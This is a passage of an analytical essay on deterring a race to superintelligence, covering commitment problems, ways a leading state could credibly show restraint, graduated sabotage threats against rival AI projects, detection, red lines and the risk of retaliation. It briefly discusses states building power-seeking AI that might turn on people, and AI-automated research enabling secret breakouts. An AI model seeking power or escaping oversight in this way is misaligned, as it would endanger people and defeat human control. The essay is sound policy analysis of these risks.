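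### Why a rising power cannot easily bind itself

A state may make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later. In a 2006 article, the political scientist Robert Powell treated this as a cause of war. Cebul and colleagues summarise the idea by saying that a commitment problem arises when a deal would shift the balance of power so far that nobody could enforce the deal afterwards.

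Suppose two states divide something worth 100 each year. If the declining state fought now, it could secure 40 a year after the costs of war. If it waited until next year, its rival would be so much stronger that fighting would secure only 10 a year. The rising state would promise 40 a year to avoid a war, but next year it could cut the payment to 10, and the declining state could do no better by fighting. Over ten years, fighting now brings the declining state 400, while accepting all 100 this year and 10 a year afterward would bring only 190. It therefore fights, even though both sides fully understand the situation and a kept promise would have left both better off.

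A state that halts alone is in the position of the declining state, because its rival could pull ahead and then break any promise, including one to share the benefits of superintelligence. If both states halt, this problem doesn't arise while the halt lasts, because neither pulls ahead.

### How a leading state could show restraint

A leader that will not halt can still try to convince others that it will not abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this, with the aim of making rivals less likely to attack the country before it gains a decisive strategic advantage. The paper defines "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival.

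Restraint would also give a rival less reason to race. In the last section, a state that expected domination whether it halted or lost its programme (H and M both −100) would race unless the extra cost exceeded 20. If credible American restraint raised both values to −20, an extra cost of just over 12 would deter it.

A bare promise costs nothing to make, so Patell and Guest look for signals that would be costly to an aggressive state. They distinguish four kinds by when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost.

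| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may care little about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | Immediately, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis | An aggressive state would pay them too |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay them too |
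| Reducible costs | Immediately, but it recovers them by keeping its word | Assets held by a third party | The assets may be worth less than domination |

Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive state will accept any loss that a restrained state would. Both want to avoid an attack before they gain the advantage, but the aggressive state has more to gain because it hopes to dominate afterwards. Outsiders therefore can't use the loss to tell the two apart. Tying hands can work in principle, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as what an aggressive state would gain by domination.

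Patell and Guest identify two problems that make such a penalty hard to arrange. The power-shift problem is that AI may make a country so much richer and stronger that a penalty that looks enormous today becomes trivial. The type-shift problem is that a state's "type", meaning how much it would want to exploit its advantage, can change. Type is usually fixed in these models, but an election can replace a restrained government, and power may change the people who hold it.

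One of the more promising proposals is to hold assets in escrow, meaning with a third party. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. A dominant United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike its rival and the host country at the same time.

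The most ambitious measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would remove the option of trampling. The United States might build only AI systems that lacked the dangerous capabilities, or systems that refused to use them even when the government asked. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse that reliably. A rival would also have to confirm that the systems it knew about had these limits and that no secret systems existed. Even then, ordinary scientific work by AI could produce new weapons, and a restricted system might help build an unrestricted successor.

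Other guarantees would apply to weapons. An "active shield" would be a weapon that could fire only after an enemy attack, but its owner might trigger it by faking one. A lock that disabled a missile over a particular country's territory would be simpler, since it would depend only on the missile's location. Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would automatically shut down important American assets if the United States struck first. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

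They think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic of these measures today, and their near-term proposals are more modest. AI companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike and earlier notice of covert action. Each proposal would be weak alone, and some could backfire. For instance, new rules for secret weapons programmes might suggest that the United States was about to produce weapons designed by AI.

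The prospects improve if the rival is uncertain whether the United States will trample it. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a rival loses c if it attacks early, and V if it waits and the United States tramples it. It waits only if the chance of being trampled is no more than c/V. If c is 20 and V is 100, that limit is 20%.

Suppose the rival sees a 40% chance that the United States would trample it after gaining a decisive advantage. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain that advantage, it attacks. If it instead sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States will get it, the overall chance of being trampled falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%, and the rival waits. The model also assumes that an attack always works. If an attack would succeed only half the time, the rival would attack only if the chance of being trampled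 were above 40%, rather than 20%.

A rival may also expect to catch up eventually, so American restraint would have to last only until then. Assurances that would not satisfy a rival convinced of the worst could therefore be enough for one that has doubts. For this reason, Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military potential of advanced AI. But the US government has limited influence over what other countries believe about the technology, and AI companies have a strong incentive to make it sound as powerful as possible, because that attracts investors.

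## What can graduated threats do to a state that will not stop?

In their September 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Khoja quote the equal-cost argument and then suppose, for the sake of argument, that it is right about the rival, which will pursue superintelligence at all costs. They think threats would still help, because a threat that fails to stop a programme can make it slower, more expensive or less dangerous.

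They claim that graduated threats have five effects on such a state. Early, mild attacks show the rival that others are serious. The rival has to spend on protection what it could have spent on research. Its bid for dominance slows down. It has a reason to avoid the methods that others have singled out as most dangerous. And if it carries on, it reveals what it intends. They add that in practice no state would race at all costs if it expected such a response, so the threat would deter after all.

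The equal-cost argument explains why a state might race, but it explains little about how the state would race or how fast. Most of the five effects could therefore occur even if halting were exactly as bad for the state as being disrupted.

### Mild attacks as a warning

A government may ignore a threat because it has heard many like it. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American officials might take a Chinese threat against their AI projects for a bluff. A small act of sabotage is more convincing than another statement, because the state that carries it out risks retaliation. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis also thinks that escalating step by step could convince a target that the attacker is determined.

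This does not by itself answer the equal-cost argument, which already assumes that the target believes the threat. Belief matters more when the upper rungs of the ladder include some punishment. In the earlier example, success is worth 100 to the state, halting and losing the programme are both worth 0, and disruption has a 90% chance of working, so racing has an expected value of 10. Suppose the state's rival threatens to follow a successful disruption with a punishment of 15, and the state thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will carry out the threat. The expected punishment is 0.9 × 0.5 × 15 = 6.75, which is less than 10, so the state races. If early attacks raise the state's estimate to 80%, the expected punishment is 10.8 and the state stops.

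An attack is a warning only if the target recognises it as one. A corrupted training run can look like an ordinary bug, and a target that blames its own engineers learns nothing about its rival. Although denial can work without attribution, an attack meant as a signal works only if the target knows at least roughly who objects and to what. The attacker could explain itself in private, but it could then no longer deny responsibility.

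Using sabotage as a warning may also make later sabotage harder. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise the possibility that each side will strengthen its defences against every method the other uses, until none of them works. If an attacker exploits a security flaw as a warning, the flaw will probably have been fixed by the time the attacker wants to stop a training run.

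### The cost of protection

A state that expects an attack has to protect its project whether or not the attack comes. Hendrycks and Khoja think that defending today's AI industry would take a lot of time and effort and make it less competitive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They thought it very unlikely that quick fixes over a few months could raise a company to level four or five.

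Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim that it had. Even a false claim might leave the United States unable to trust its own models with military work, and a decisive strategic advantage would have to come from that work.

All of this adds to k, the extra loss a state takes from racing under threat. In the example, k must exceed 10 to deter a state, so a state facing a k of 5 will still race but end up 5 worse off. No k will deter a state that will race whatever its losses, but those losses still slow it, because an engineer who is securing a data centre cannot also be designing the next model.

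However, protection may work. If the same state spent another 10 on bunkers and security, and this cut the chance of disruption from 90% to 70%, the value of racing would rise from 5 to 15 and the programme would be three times as likely to survive. MAIM's advocates ask states not to harden their projects, so they can hardly treat the expense of hardening as a pure gain.

### How much delay matters

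Suppose that, at their present speeds, the leading state is 8 months from starting an intelligence recursion and its rival is 12 months away. If attacks and extra security reduce the leader to a fraction f of its speed, it needs 8/f months. The rival starts first only if 8/f is more than 12, so the leader must lose more than a third of its speed. If the leader loses a quarter, it still starts first, after about 10.7 months.

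A smaller slowdown can still help the rival a good deal. If the leader loses a quarter of its speed, its head start shrinks from 4 months to 1.3. If automated research runs at ten times the old pace, a 4-month head start lets the leader do 40 months' worth of research before its rival automates, while a 1.3-month head start allows only about 13.

But MAIM is supposed to be mutual, so the rival should expect attacks too. If both sides lose half their speed, the leader arrives after 16 months and the rival after 24. The order is the same, but the first recursion starts 8 months later than it would without attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a reciprocal slowdown, and for that reason they don't count MAIM as a form of racing, even though slowing one's competitors is a normal aim in a race.

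Slowing both sides equally could leave the rival worse off than if neither had been slowed, because it lengthens the leader's head start from 4 months to 8. This makes no difference while both sides remain at half speed, since the leader's automated research then runs at five times the old pace instead of ten, and 8 × 5 is 40 months' worth of research, the same as 4 × 10. But if the leader's new systems could protect it from further sabotage, it would work at the full rate for 8 months and do 80 months' worth of research before its rival automated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to worry about this, since they think large projects may be able to use so many AIs to find and fix bugs that even a state would struggle to break into their systems.

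Narrowing the gap and gaining time are separate aims. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper said that stealing a rival's model is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it reduces the difference in capability. If theft saved the follower 3 months, the leader's 4-month head start would shrink to 1 month, but neither side would have slowed down and a recursion would be as close as before.

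Such a slowdown is unlikely to last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and better chips, which don't depend on concentrating huge numbers of chips in one place. As these improvements accumulate and developers learn to spread training across many sites, a state will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without a large data centre that others could attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a time but probably could not halt it permanently. Abecassis reports a similar pattern in tabletop exercises, where both sides usually continued at reduced speed.

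Still, a temporary delay could be valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Halving the speed would double the time they have. Laws and treaties also take time to make, and better AI cannot speed that up much. Everyone gets these benefits, including the slowed state if it uses the time.

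### Steering a state towards a safer method

In the most important part of the reply, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to especially risky kinds of development, such as an intelligence recursion. A rival that insists on building advanced AI would then have a reason to use other methods.

The equal-cost argument compares only racing and halting. Suppose instead that a state has three ways to continue. It could run a recursion openly in its large data centres. It could run one secretly on fewer chips spread across hidden sites, which would be slower and more expensive. Or it could develop AI gradually under its rival's monitoring, which would bring large benefits but no chance of domination. If H and M are both 0, each method is worth (1 − q)W − k. The figures are again illustrative.

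| Method | Value of success (W) | Chance of disruption (q) | Extra cost (k) | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recursion | 100 | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Slower, monitored development | 30 | 10% | 1 | 26 |
| Hidden recursion | 80 | 50% | 20 | 20 |

Without a threat, the state would choose open recursion and expect a payoff of 100. Under threat, its best option is monitored development. The threat moves the state away from the most dangerous method, even though the state does not halt and halting would still be exactly as bad for it as being disrupted. On these figures, Hendrycks and Khoja are right.

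The result depends on the hidden route being risky enough. If the chance of disrupting a hidden recursion fell below 42.5%, that route would be worth more than 26 and the state would hide. A rival that could stop 80% of the hidden projects it found would therefore need at least a 53% chance of finding one to deter hiding. The state would also hide if the extra cost of the hidden route fell from 20 to 10, even with a 50% chance of disruption.

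The rival must also leave monitored development alone. If the state thought its rival was more than 30% likely to sabotage that work too, hiding would again be the better choice. A threat against all advanced AI, however forceful, therefore does less to prevent a secret recursion than a threat that credibly exempts slower work.

How much the state values the slower route matters even more. In the example, the state hides its recursion if it values success by that route at less than about 23. A state that cared only about being first to superintelligence might value it at nothing. It would then consider only the odds that its recursion survives, which are 50% if hidden and 10% if open. So the threat might lead the rival that Hendrycks and Khoja imagine, one that races at all costs, to hide its recursion. They could answer that such a rival might accept the slower route if it also led to superintelligence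 in the end. That would be true if the rival wanted the technology itself, but not if it wanted to dominate with it.

A state that fears losing control is easier to steer. Suppose a recursion carries a one-in-five chance of losing control, which the state values at −300. Completing a hidden recursion is then worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 300 = 4, and attempting one is worth 0.5 × 4 − 20 = −18. Monitored development would remain far better than hiding even if the rival was unlikely to find a secret project.

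### What defiance reveals

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency and talks, despite several rounds of escalation, gives other states "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Those states could then justify "sober next steps." How strongly this behavior indicates belligerence depends on how often a state without such intentions would act the same way.

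Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that its rival is bidding for dominance. It thinks a state making such a bid would build bunkers 90% of the time, and an innocent state that only feared thieves, terrorists or foreign attack would build them 60% of the time. If it discovers a bunker, it should raise its estimate from 30% to just 39%. If innocent states built bunkers only 10% of the time, the estimate would rise to 79%. Threats make the 60% case more likely than the 10% case, because they give innocent states another reason to build.

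Refusing inspection can be stronger evidence. If a state bidding for dominance would refuse 80% of the time and an innocent one 20% of the time, adding a refusal to the evidence from the bunker raises the estimate from 39% to 72%. Some innocent states would refuse in order to protect military or commercial secrets. They would have less reason to refuse inspections that exposed very little, such as checks on where chips are, so refusing those would be stronger evidence.

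Good evidence can help the threatening government win over allies and its own public, but it does nothing to restrain the rival. It may also come too late to be of much use, because the milder kinds of sabotage may no longer work once the bunkers are finished.

### How threats can make a race more dangerous

A state that expects attacks once its recursion begins will want to finish quickly. Suppose its rival has a 20% chance of stopping the recursion each month. A six-month recursion would then have a 26% chance of surviving, and a two-month one a 64% chance. The state could save time by skipping safety tests at the stage of development when losing control is most likely.

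The state could also take resources from safety work to defend its project. Suppose a project spends 80% of its resources on capabilities, 10% on safety and 10% on security, and is 8 months from its goal. A threat forces it to raise security to 25%. If the extra resources come entirely from capabilities, the project takes 9.8 months and does 23% more safety work than it would have without the threat. If safety falls to 3% and capabilities to 72%, the project takes 8.9 months and does a third as much safety work as it would have without the threat. The threat slows the project in both cases, but makes it safer only if the share spent on safety is protected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fierce competition to pull people and AI systems away from safety and towards building capabilities and fending off adversaries.

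Threats may also encourage secrecy. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that both sides would have strong incentives for extreme secrecy and counter-espionage, and that one might spread false information to understate its progress. Such deception would undermine MAIM, but it would be rational for a state trying to avoid sabotage.

Several American analysts already recommend something similar. Mazarr would guard against a preventive strike by hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the country's AI infrastructure, and Frelinger and Mueller also want to make it more resilient. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to accepting MAIM, in which the United States would harden its projects, make its progress hard to judge and commit to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without close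 coordination on red lines and escalation ladders. These proposals are weak evidence of what governments will do. But Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want to prevent a war, so a state need not be bent on domination to respond to threats this way.

Successful hardening creates a further danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better security, and perhaps AI-assisted surveillance, to make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. They also note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars involving states with advanced cyber forces. The threat would then depend on missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

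They imagine how this could go wrong. One state has started to hide its most advanced work, and its rival mistakenly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most powerful system yet. To keep its threat believable, the rival considers firing missiles at the data centre, at the risk of nuclear escalation. This could happen even if some projects are not impregnable, because a state with good missiles but poor hackers might see no alternative to a missile strike long before a stronger cyber power did.

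Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss whether deterrence could make AI systems themselves more dangerous. States that expect to struggle against a powerful adversary have a reason to build AI that seeks power on their behalf, and such systems might be more likely to turn on people in general. But states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so it isn't clear how much deterrence would add to this risk. Because deterrence could provide more time for safety research, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether it would make misaligned AI more or less likely overall. They cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

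Hendrycks and Khoja answer many such objections by arguing that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States that feared domination would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed a doctrine for it, and their targets would have reason to hide. On this view, MAIM's threats, which come with warnings, inspections and limits, should be compared with attacks that come without them.

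That is a good answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world in which nobody would think of sabotage. It works less well for hardening, because anyone who counts a rival's spending on bunkers as a benefit of the threat must also accept that the threat is partly responsible for the protection the bunkers provide.

### Would any state race at all costs?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats would be useful even against a rival willing to accept any harm, but they say they do not believe such a rival exists. They expect that a state that foresaw the whole sequence of responses would not accept unlimited harm in a bid for dominance. They offer this as a judgement and cite no cases.

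The equal-cost argument assumes only an ordinary, calculating government. In the example, a state facing a 90% chance of disruption and an extra cost of 5 races because the gamble is worth 5 to it. It would give up if the extra cost rose to 11. Probably few governments would accept the destruction of their country for the sake of an AI programme, but that does not show that an extra cost of 5 would deter this one.

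The claim applies to such a state only if the expected response includes something worse than losing the programme. The "sober next steps" could be worse than that if they extend to the broader hostilities at the top of the ladder, but then the losses are no longer equal. Hendrycks and Khoja do not say how severe those steps would be, so it is hard to tell how much of the deterrence comes from graduated sabotage and how much from the fear of war.

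A state's determination to race can also change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the world was not yet in a race, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between leading companies and countries. In their illustrative payoffs, a state whose opponent holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. If the opponent races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is an advantage only when the opponent races too.

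On those payoffs, a threat removes a state's reason to race if it convinces the state that its opponent will have to hold back as well. But if the threat looks like an attempt to hold the state down while its opponent gets ahead, it may make the state determined to race.

### What someone has to detect

All five effects remain if M equals H, though warnings then do little to deter unless punishment backs them. The effects differ much more in what someone must notice for them to work.

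| Effect | What someone has to detect |
|---|---|
| Warning | The target must notice the attack and understand the reason for it |
| Cost of protection | Nothing, as long as the target fears that its rival could find the project |
| Delay through sabotage | The attacker must find the project and a way into it |
| Safer methods | The threatening state must be able to tell a recursion from permitted work |
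| Revealed intent | Others must see the hardening or the refusal; a project that stays hidden reveals nothing |

Making a state divert resources to protection is the least demanding aim, because fear is enough to achieve it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise allows that the threat of sabotage alone might lead countries to police themselves and keep AI progress slow. Steering a state towards safer methods is the most demanding aim, because the threatening state must recognise the dangerous method, find it if it is hidden, and refrain from attacking anything else.

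It also has to do this quickly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a formal model of AI companies that have agreed to slow down but see each other's new capabilities only after a lag. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead a company can build before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. A state that had accepted monitored development would face much the same temptation, although the model covers only companies and does not include missiles or sabotage.

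The temptation may grow the longer the arrangement lasts. Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI, and argue that rivals must be able to detect and stop a breakout faster than that. Once a state has systems that can automate AI research, its breakout time may be very short, even with little computing power. Slow, monitored development could eventually produce such systems too. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might then have to delete them and go back to weaker ones, but admit that the deletion would be difficult to verify.

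## Could a state detect the danger, disrupt the programme and risk the response?

Many of the earlier examples assumed that disruption had a 90% chance of stopping a programme, and both arguments depend on that figure. As this probability, q, falls, racing becomes a better gamble, which strengthens the equal-cost argument. A lower q also makes graduated threats less effective, because they steer a state towards safer methods only if the dangerous ones are likely to fail.

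For disruption to work, a rival has to detect the danger in time, decide to act and then succeed. If d, a and s are the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps went well, then

q = d × a × s

If d is 80%, a is 70% and s is 80%, q is only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%. With success worth 100 and both halting and disruption worth 0, racing is then worth 55, compared with 10 when q is 90%, and the break-even punishment is 123 rather than 11. If d, a and s were each 90%, q would still be only 73%. Each would have to be about 97% for q to reach 90%.

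These figures are illustrative, like the earlier ones. A state also acts on its own estimate of q, which may be far off. If it wrongly thinks its rival is bluffing, it may race and be attacked.

### Seeing a project from outside

A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants and leaves radioactive traces. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall points out that advanced AI needs only computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but the building looks much the same whether its computers are used to answer customers' questions or to design the next generation of AI.

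Arnold explains in a commentary for AI Frontiers how a government could misjudge a rival's progress. Chips, computing power and data centres are the obvious things to track, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. An intelligence agency could therefore count a rival's chips correctly and still miss an advance. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

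False alarms could start a conflict. Arnold imagines the United States watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when China is really preparing a nationwide cloud service. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of bidding for dominance in any year, and an intelligence service would recognise a real bid 80% of the time but also raise a false alarm in 20% of the years without one. An alarm would then have only a 31% chance of being correct.

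Two governments may not agree on who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.

Detection is also likely to be easier for one side than the other. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories have poor security and an open society is easier for spies to work in. Delaney also expects China to track American AI closely and competently. The United States benefits from leading Chinese companies increasingly publishing their models, but a published model reveals little about what its developer is doing next. If China had a 90% chance of detecting an American bid, the United States had a 50% chance of detecting a Chinese one, and a and s were as before, q would be 50% for an American project and 28% for a Chinese one. The threat would then restrain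 the United States more than China, which is a problem for a scheme that depends on both sides holding back.

More spying would help a state see how far a rival has got, but the same access would let its spies steal the rival's methods. Arnold doubts that either side would tolerate this for the sake of stability.

### Does automated research have a starting point?

Wildeford and Delaney note that AI has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. A state can approach superintelligence through what strategists call salami slicing, taking small steps that never look serious enough to justify an attack.

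Hendrycks, quoted in MIRI's essay, answers that an intelligence recursion would probably last for months, long enough for a rival to notice and sabotage it. Abecassis replies in the essay that AI's contribution to research will rise smoothly, and that some people expect a recursion to move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond.

Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably already visible, because AI engineering now depends so much on coding agents. If so, the process began without crossing MAIM's main red line, which covers only fully autonomous research, and gave other governments no obvious moment to object.

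States could instead limit how much AI speeds up research, but a foreign government would have to estimate the speedup from outside. Suppose two states agree that AI may speed up research by no more than ten times. If AI now doubles the leader's research speed, and that multiple grows by 15% a month, the leader will reach the limit in about eleven and a half months. A rival that overestimates the multiple by half will think the leader has crossed the limit almost three months before it does, and may attack a state that is keeping to the agreement. If the multiple grew by 50% a month, the same error would shift the date by only one month, but the leader would reach the limit in just four months.

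Full automation may be easier to recognise than a particular speed, because people no longer direct the work. But it is also about the last point at which a rival could respond. Abecassis worries that the step from acceptable automation to a decisive weapon could be very short.

An earlier line would leave more time but also forbid more. Abecassis points out that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers struggle to predict what a new model can do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training. A line drawn around dangerous abilities might therefore have to cover most new models.

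Abecassis would rather draw the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. This would raise d, but it would also lower the value of halting, because a state that complied would give up much of the ordinary AI that makes halting tolerable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that inspections could help, and that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state must be able to see violations before its threat has any force, but cannot see them until the threat has secured inspections. Threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI would avoid this problem, though the threatened state would have good reason to resist such blackmail. A state might also accept inspections to avoid being attacked by mistake, so the circularity is a serious problem mainly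 when the state to be inspected has something to hide.

### Can an unclear red line deter?

A vague line can sometimes deter better than a precise one, because a state that doesn't know exactly where the line is may stop well short of it rather than go right up to it. Abecassis accepts that uncertainty about AI might make governments cautious in this way, although it might also make them reckless.

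The United States has relied for decades on ambiguity about whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. But the trigger for a response is fairly clear, since everybody would notice a large-scale Chinese attack, and only the American response is in doubt. The trigger and the response could both be unclear under MAIM, so the Taiwan policy offers only limited support for relying on ambiguity under MAIM.

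An unclear line also deters less each time a state advances without a response. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is serious, and that a serious rival would respond to each small advance 30% of the time. The first advance carries a 15% risk of a response. After three advances without one, the state should lower its estimate that the rival is serious to 26%, which reduces the risk from the next advance to 8%. To prevent this, the rival would have to respond to some advances that were not dangerous in themselves.

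Uncertainty about when rivals would disrupt a programme can deter a state only if it has something to lose. In the simplest version of the equal-cost argument, racing brings no extra costs or punishment, so a state might as well keep going until it reaches that point.

The two governments could reduce the ambiguity by talking. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that official and unofficial talks could establish which projects each side found most alarming, and that red lines could change as the technology did. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. This step falls far short of an agreement on which experiments would justify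 sabotage.

### What it would take to stop a project

MAIM's advocates think today's large AI projects are easy to disrupt because they concentrate so much computing power in one place. Mazarr counts hundreds of AI-related targets in both the United States and China, and thinks neither country could hit the other's without using nuclear weapons.

They may have different aims in mind. Interrupting one training run could require damaging only a few sites, whereas preventing a country from starting another could require damaging much of its AI industry. MAIM's advocates can settle for interrupting a run if a delay of some months is enough, but a threat that is supposed to leave a determined state with nothing has to come closer to preventing further runs.

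Dispersing a project's data centres greatly affects the odds that an attack would stop it. Suppose the project can continue if at least three data centres survive, and an attack has an 80% chance of disabling each one.

| Number of data centres | Chance that fewer than three survive |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 21% |

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows about every site and strikes them all at once, and that the strikes succeed or fail independently. It also assumes that any three working sites would be enough to do the work. If the project needed ten, it would be very vulnerable even with twenty sites. Its vulnerability therefore depends heavily on whether developers learn to divide the most advanced research among smaller sites without slowing it down much.

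Cyberattacks face a similar problem. Abecassis notes that different organisations run AI computers of different designs, so an attack would probably not spread to all of them before someone noticed and contained it, if necessary by turning off the power. He therefore expects cyberattacks to slow a programme more often than they stop it. The Stuxnet worm likewise had a limited effect on Iran's nuclear programme.

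In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* cites the strikes as evidence that missiles are fairly effective against AI systems, and claims that the attack knocked American military capabilities offline. But it doesn't say which capabilities failed or for how long, and it gives no source, so the claim is weak evidence that strikes could disrupt an AI programme.

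Even a long outage in the Gulf would be weak evidence about whether a state could stop a frontier project. An outage affects a commercial cloud service's customers immediately, but it defeats a research project only if it lasts long enough for the project to lose its lead. Developers can also keep copies of their models elsewhere and resume the work on other computers. Iran was also already in a conflict when it attacked, and its targets were in two small countries without nuclear weapons. The strikes do show that a government at war may treat a privately owned data centre as a military target, even in a third country.

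A successful attack must also come before the project can defend itself. Mazarr fears that a state could reach superintelligence first and then block the attack, which would make its rival's threat ineffective. Suppose a recursion takes six months to produce systems that can block an attack. A rival that needs three months to become confident of what is happening, one to decide and one to prepare would have a month to spare. If the recursion takes four months, the attack comes too late, however good the rival's weapons are.

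This objection is in tension with Mazarr's own view of AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and thinks many of its advantages will take years to materialise because people will still have to test discoveries and manufacture goods. If so, a state could not deploy a new missile defence as soon as its AI had designed one, and its rival would have longer to act. The veto is more plausible for cyberattacks, since a state could improve its software much faster than build interceptors.

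### Why the saboteur might hold back

A government that has found a dangerous project and can stop it may still decide not to, because the other state could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with the credibility of MAIM's threats. They point out that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

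Retaliation also raises the standard of evidence that a saboteur needs. Suppose a government values domination by its rival at −100, and its attack would succeed 80% of the time. If p is the chance that the rival's project would lead to domination, the attack prevents an average loss of 80p. If the government expects to lose 20 from retaliation, it should attack when p is above 25%. If it expects to lose 60, p has to exceed 75%, and if it expects to lose more than 80, even certainty would not justify an attack. In the earlier example, an alarm was correct 31% of the time, which would justify an attack if the expected loss from retaliation were 20 but not if it were 60.

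A state can therefore lower *a* without hiding or protecting anything, by convincing its rival that an attack would bring severe retaliation. This threat would deter the saboteur in the same way that MAIM is supposed to deter the racing state.

But a threat to retaliate also has credibility problems. Few people would believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over a corrupted training run, and retaliation would not recover the lost work. The target may also be unable to prove who was responsible. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Security Priorities* that the US government usually identifies who is behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this to the public.

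The mildest attacks are therefore the easiest for a government to order, and probably also the least likely to stop a project. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of detecting a project and would then be 80% likely to launch a cyberattack, which would have a 40% chance of ending the project. That makes q 26%. If there is also a 30% chance that the rival would follow a failed cyberattack with missiles, and these would work 80% of the time, q rises to 35%. The option to escalate helps, but not much if the government is unlikely to use it. Escalating also takes time, which a fast recursion might not allow.

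The United States has not said how it would respond to the theft or sabotage of AI, and Gekker and colleagues think this may encourage adversaries to try it. They consulted more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked a national strategy for deterring such attacks as their top priority. The proposed strategy would include a detailed, largely secret plan for officials and a shorter, less specific public statement. The suggested penalties include sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

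This is sensible advice for American security. Following it would also weaken MAIM, because anything that deters China from sabotaging American AI makes it safer for American companies to race. But sanctions alone are better suited to preventing theft, and would probably not stop a government that believed its survival was at stake.

A government must also believe the danger is great enough to justify the risk. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see AI as a gradual competition in which using the technology widely matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect a profound strategic disadvantage soon. CNAS finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Leaders who think this way would have little reason to order an attack, though a sudden American breakthrough could change their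 minds.

There is also a strong presumption against using force first. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments treat AI training as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. MAIM would work only if governments came to regard some training as close to an act of war.

### The CNAS report and the reaction in China

On 27 August 2026 CNAS, an American think tank, published a report that openly raised the possibility of stopping a Chinese project by force. The report, by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, considers what would happen if AGI were imminent or already existed, but does not predict whether it will arrive. In this scenario China may be ahead and the United States may be the saboteur, which reverses the usual roles in the debate over MAIM.

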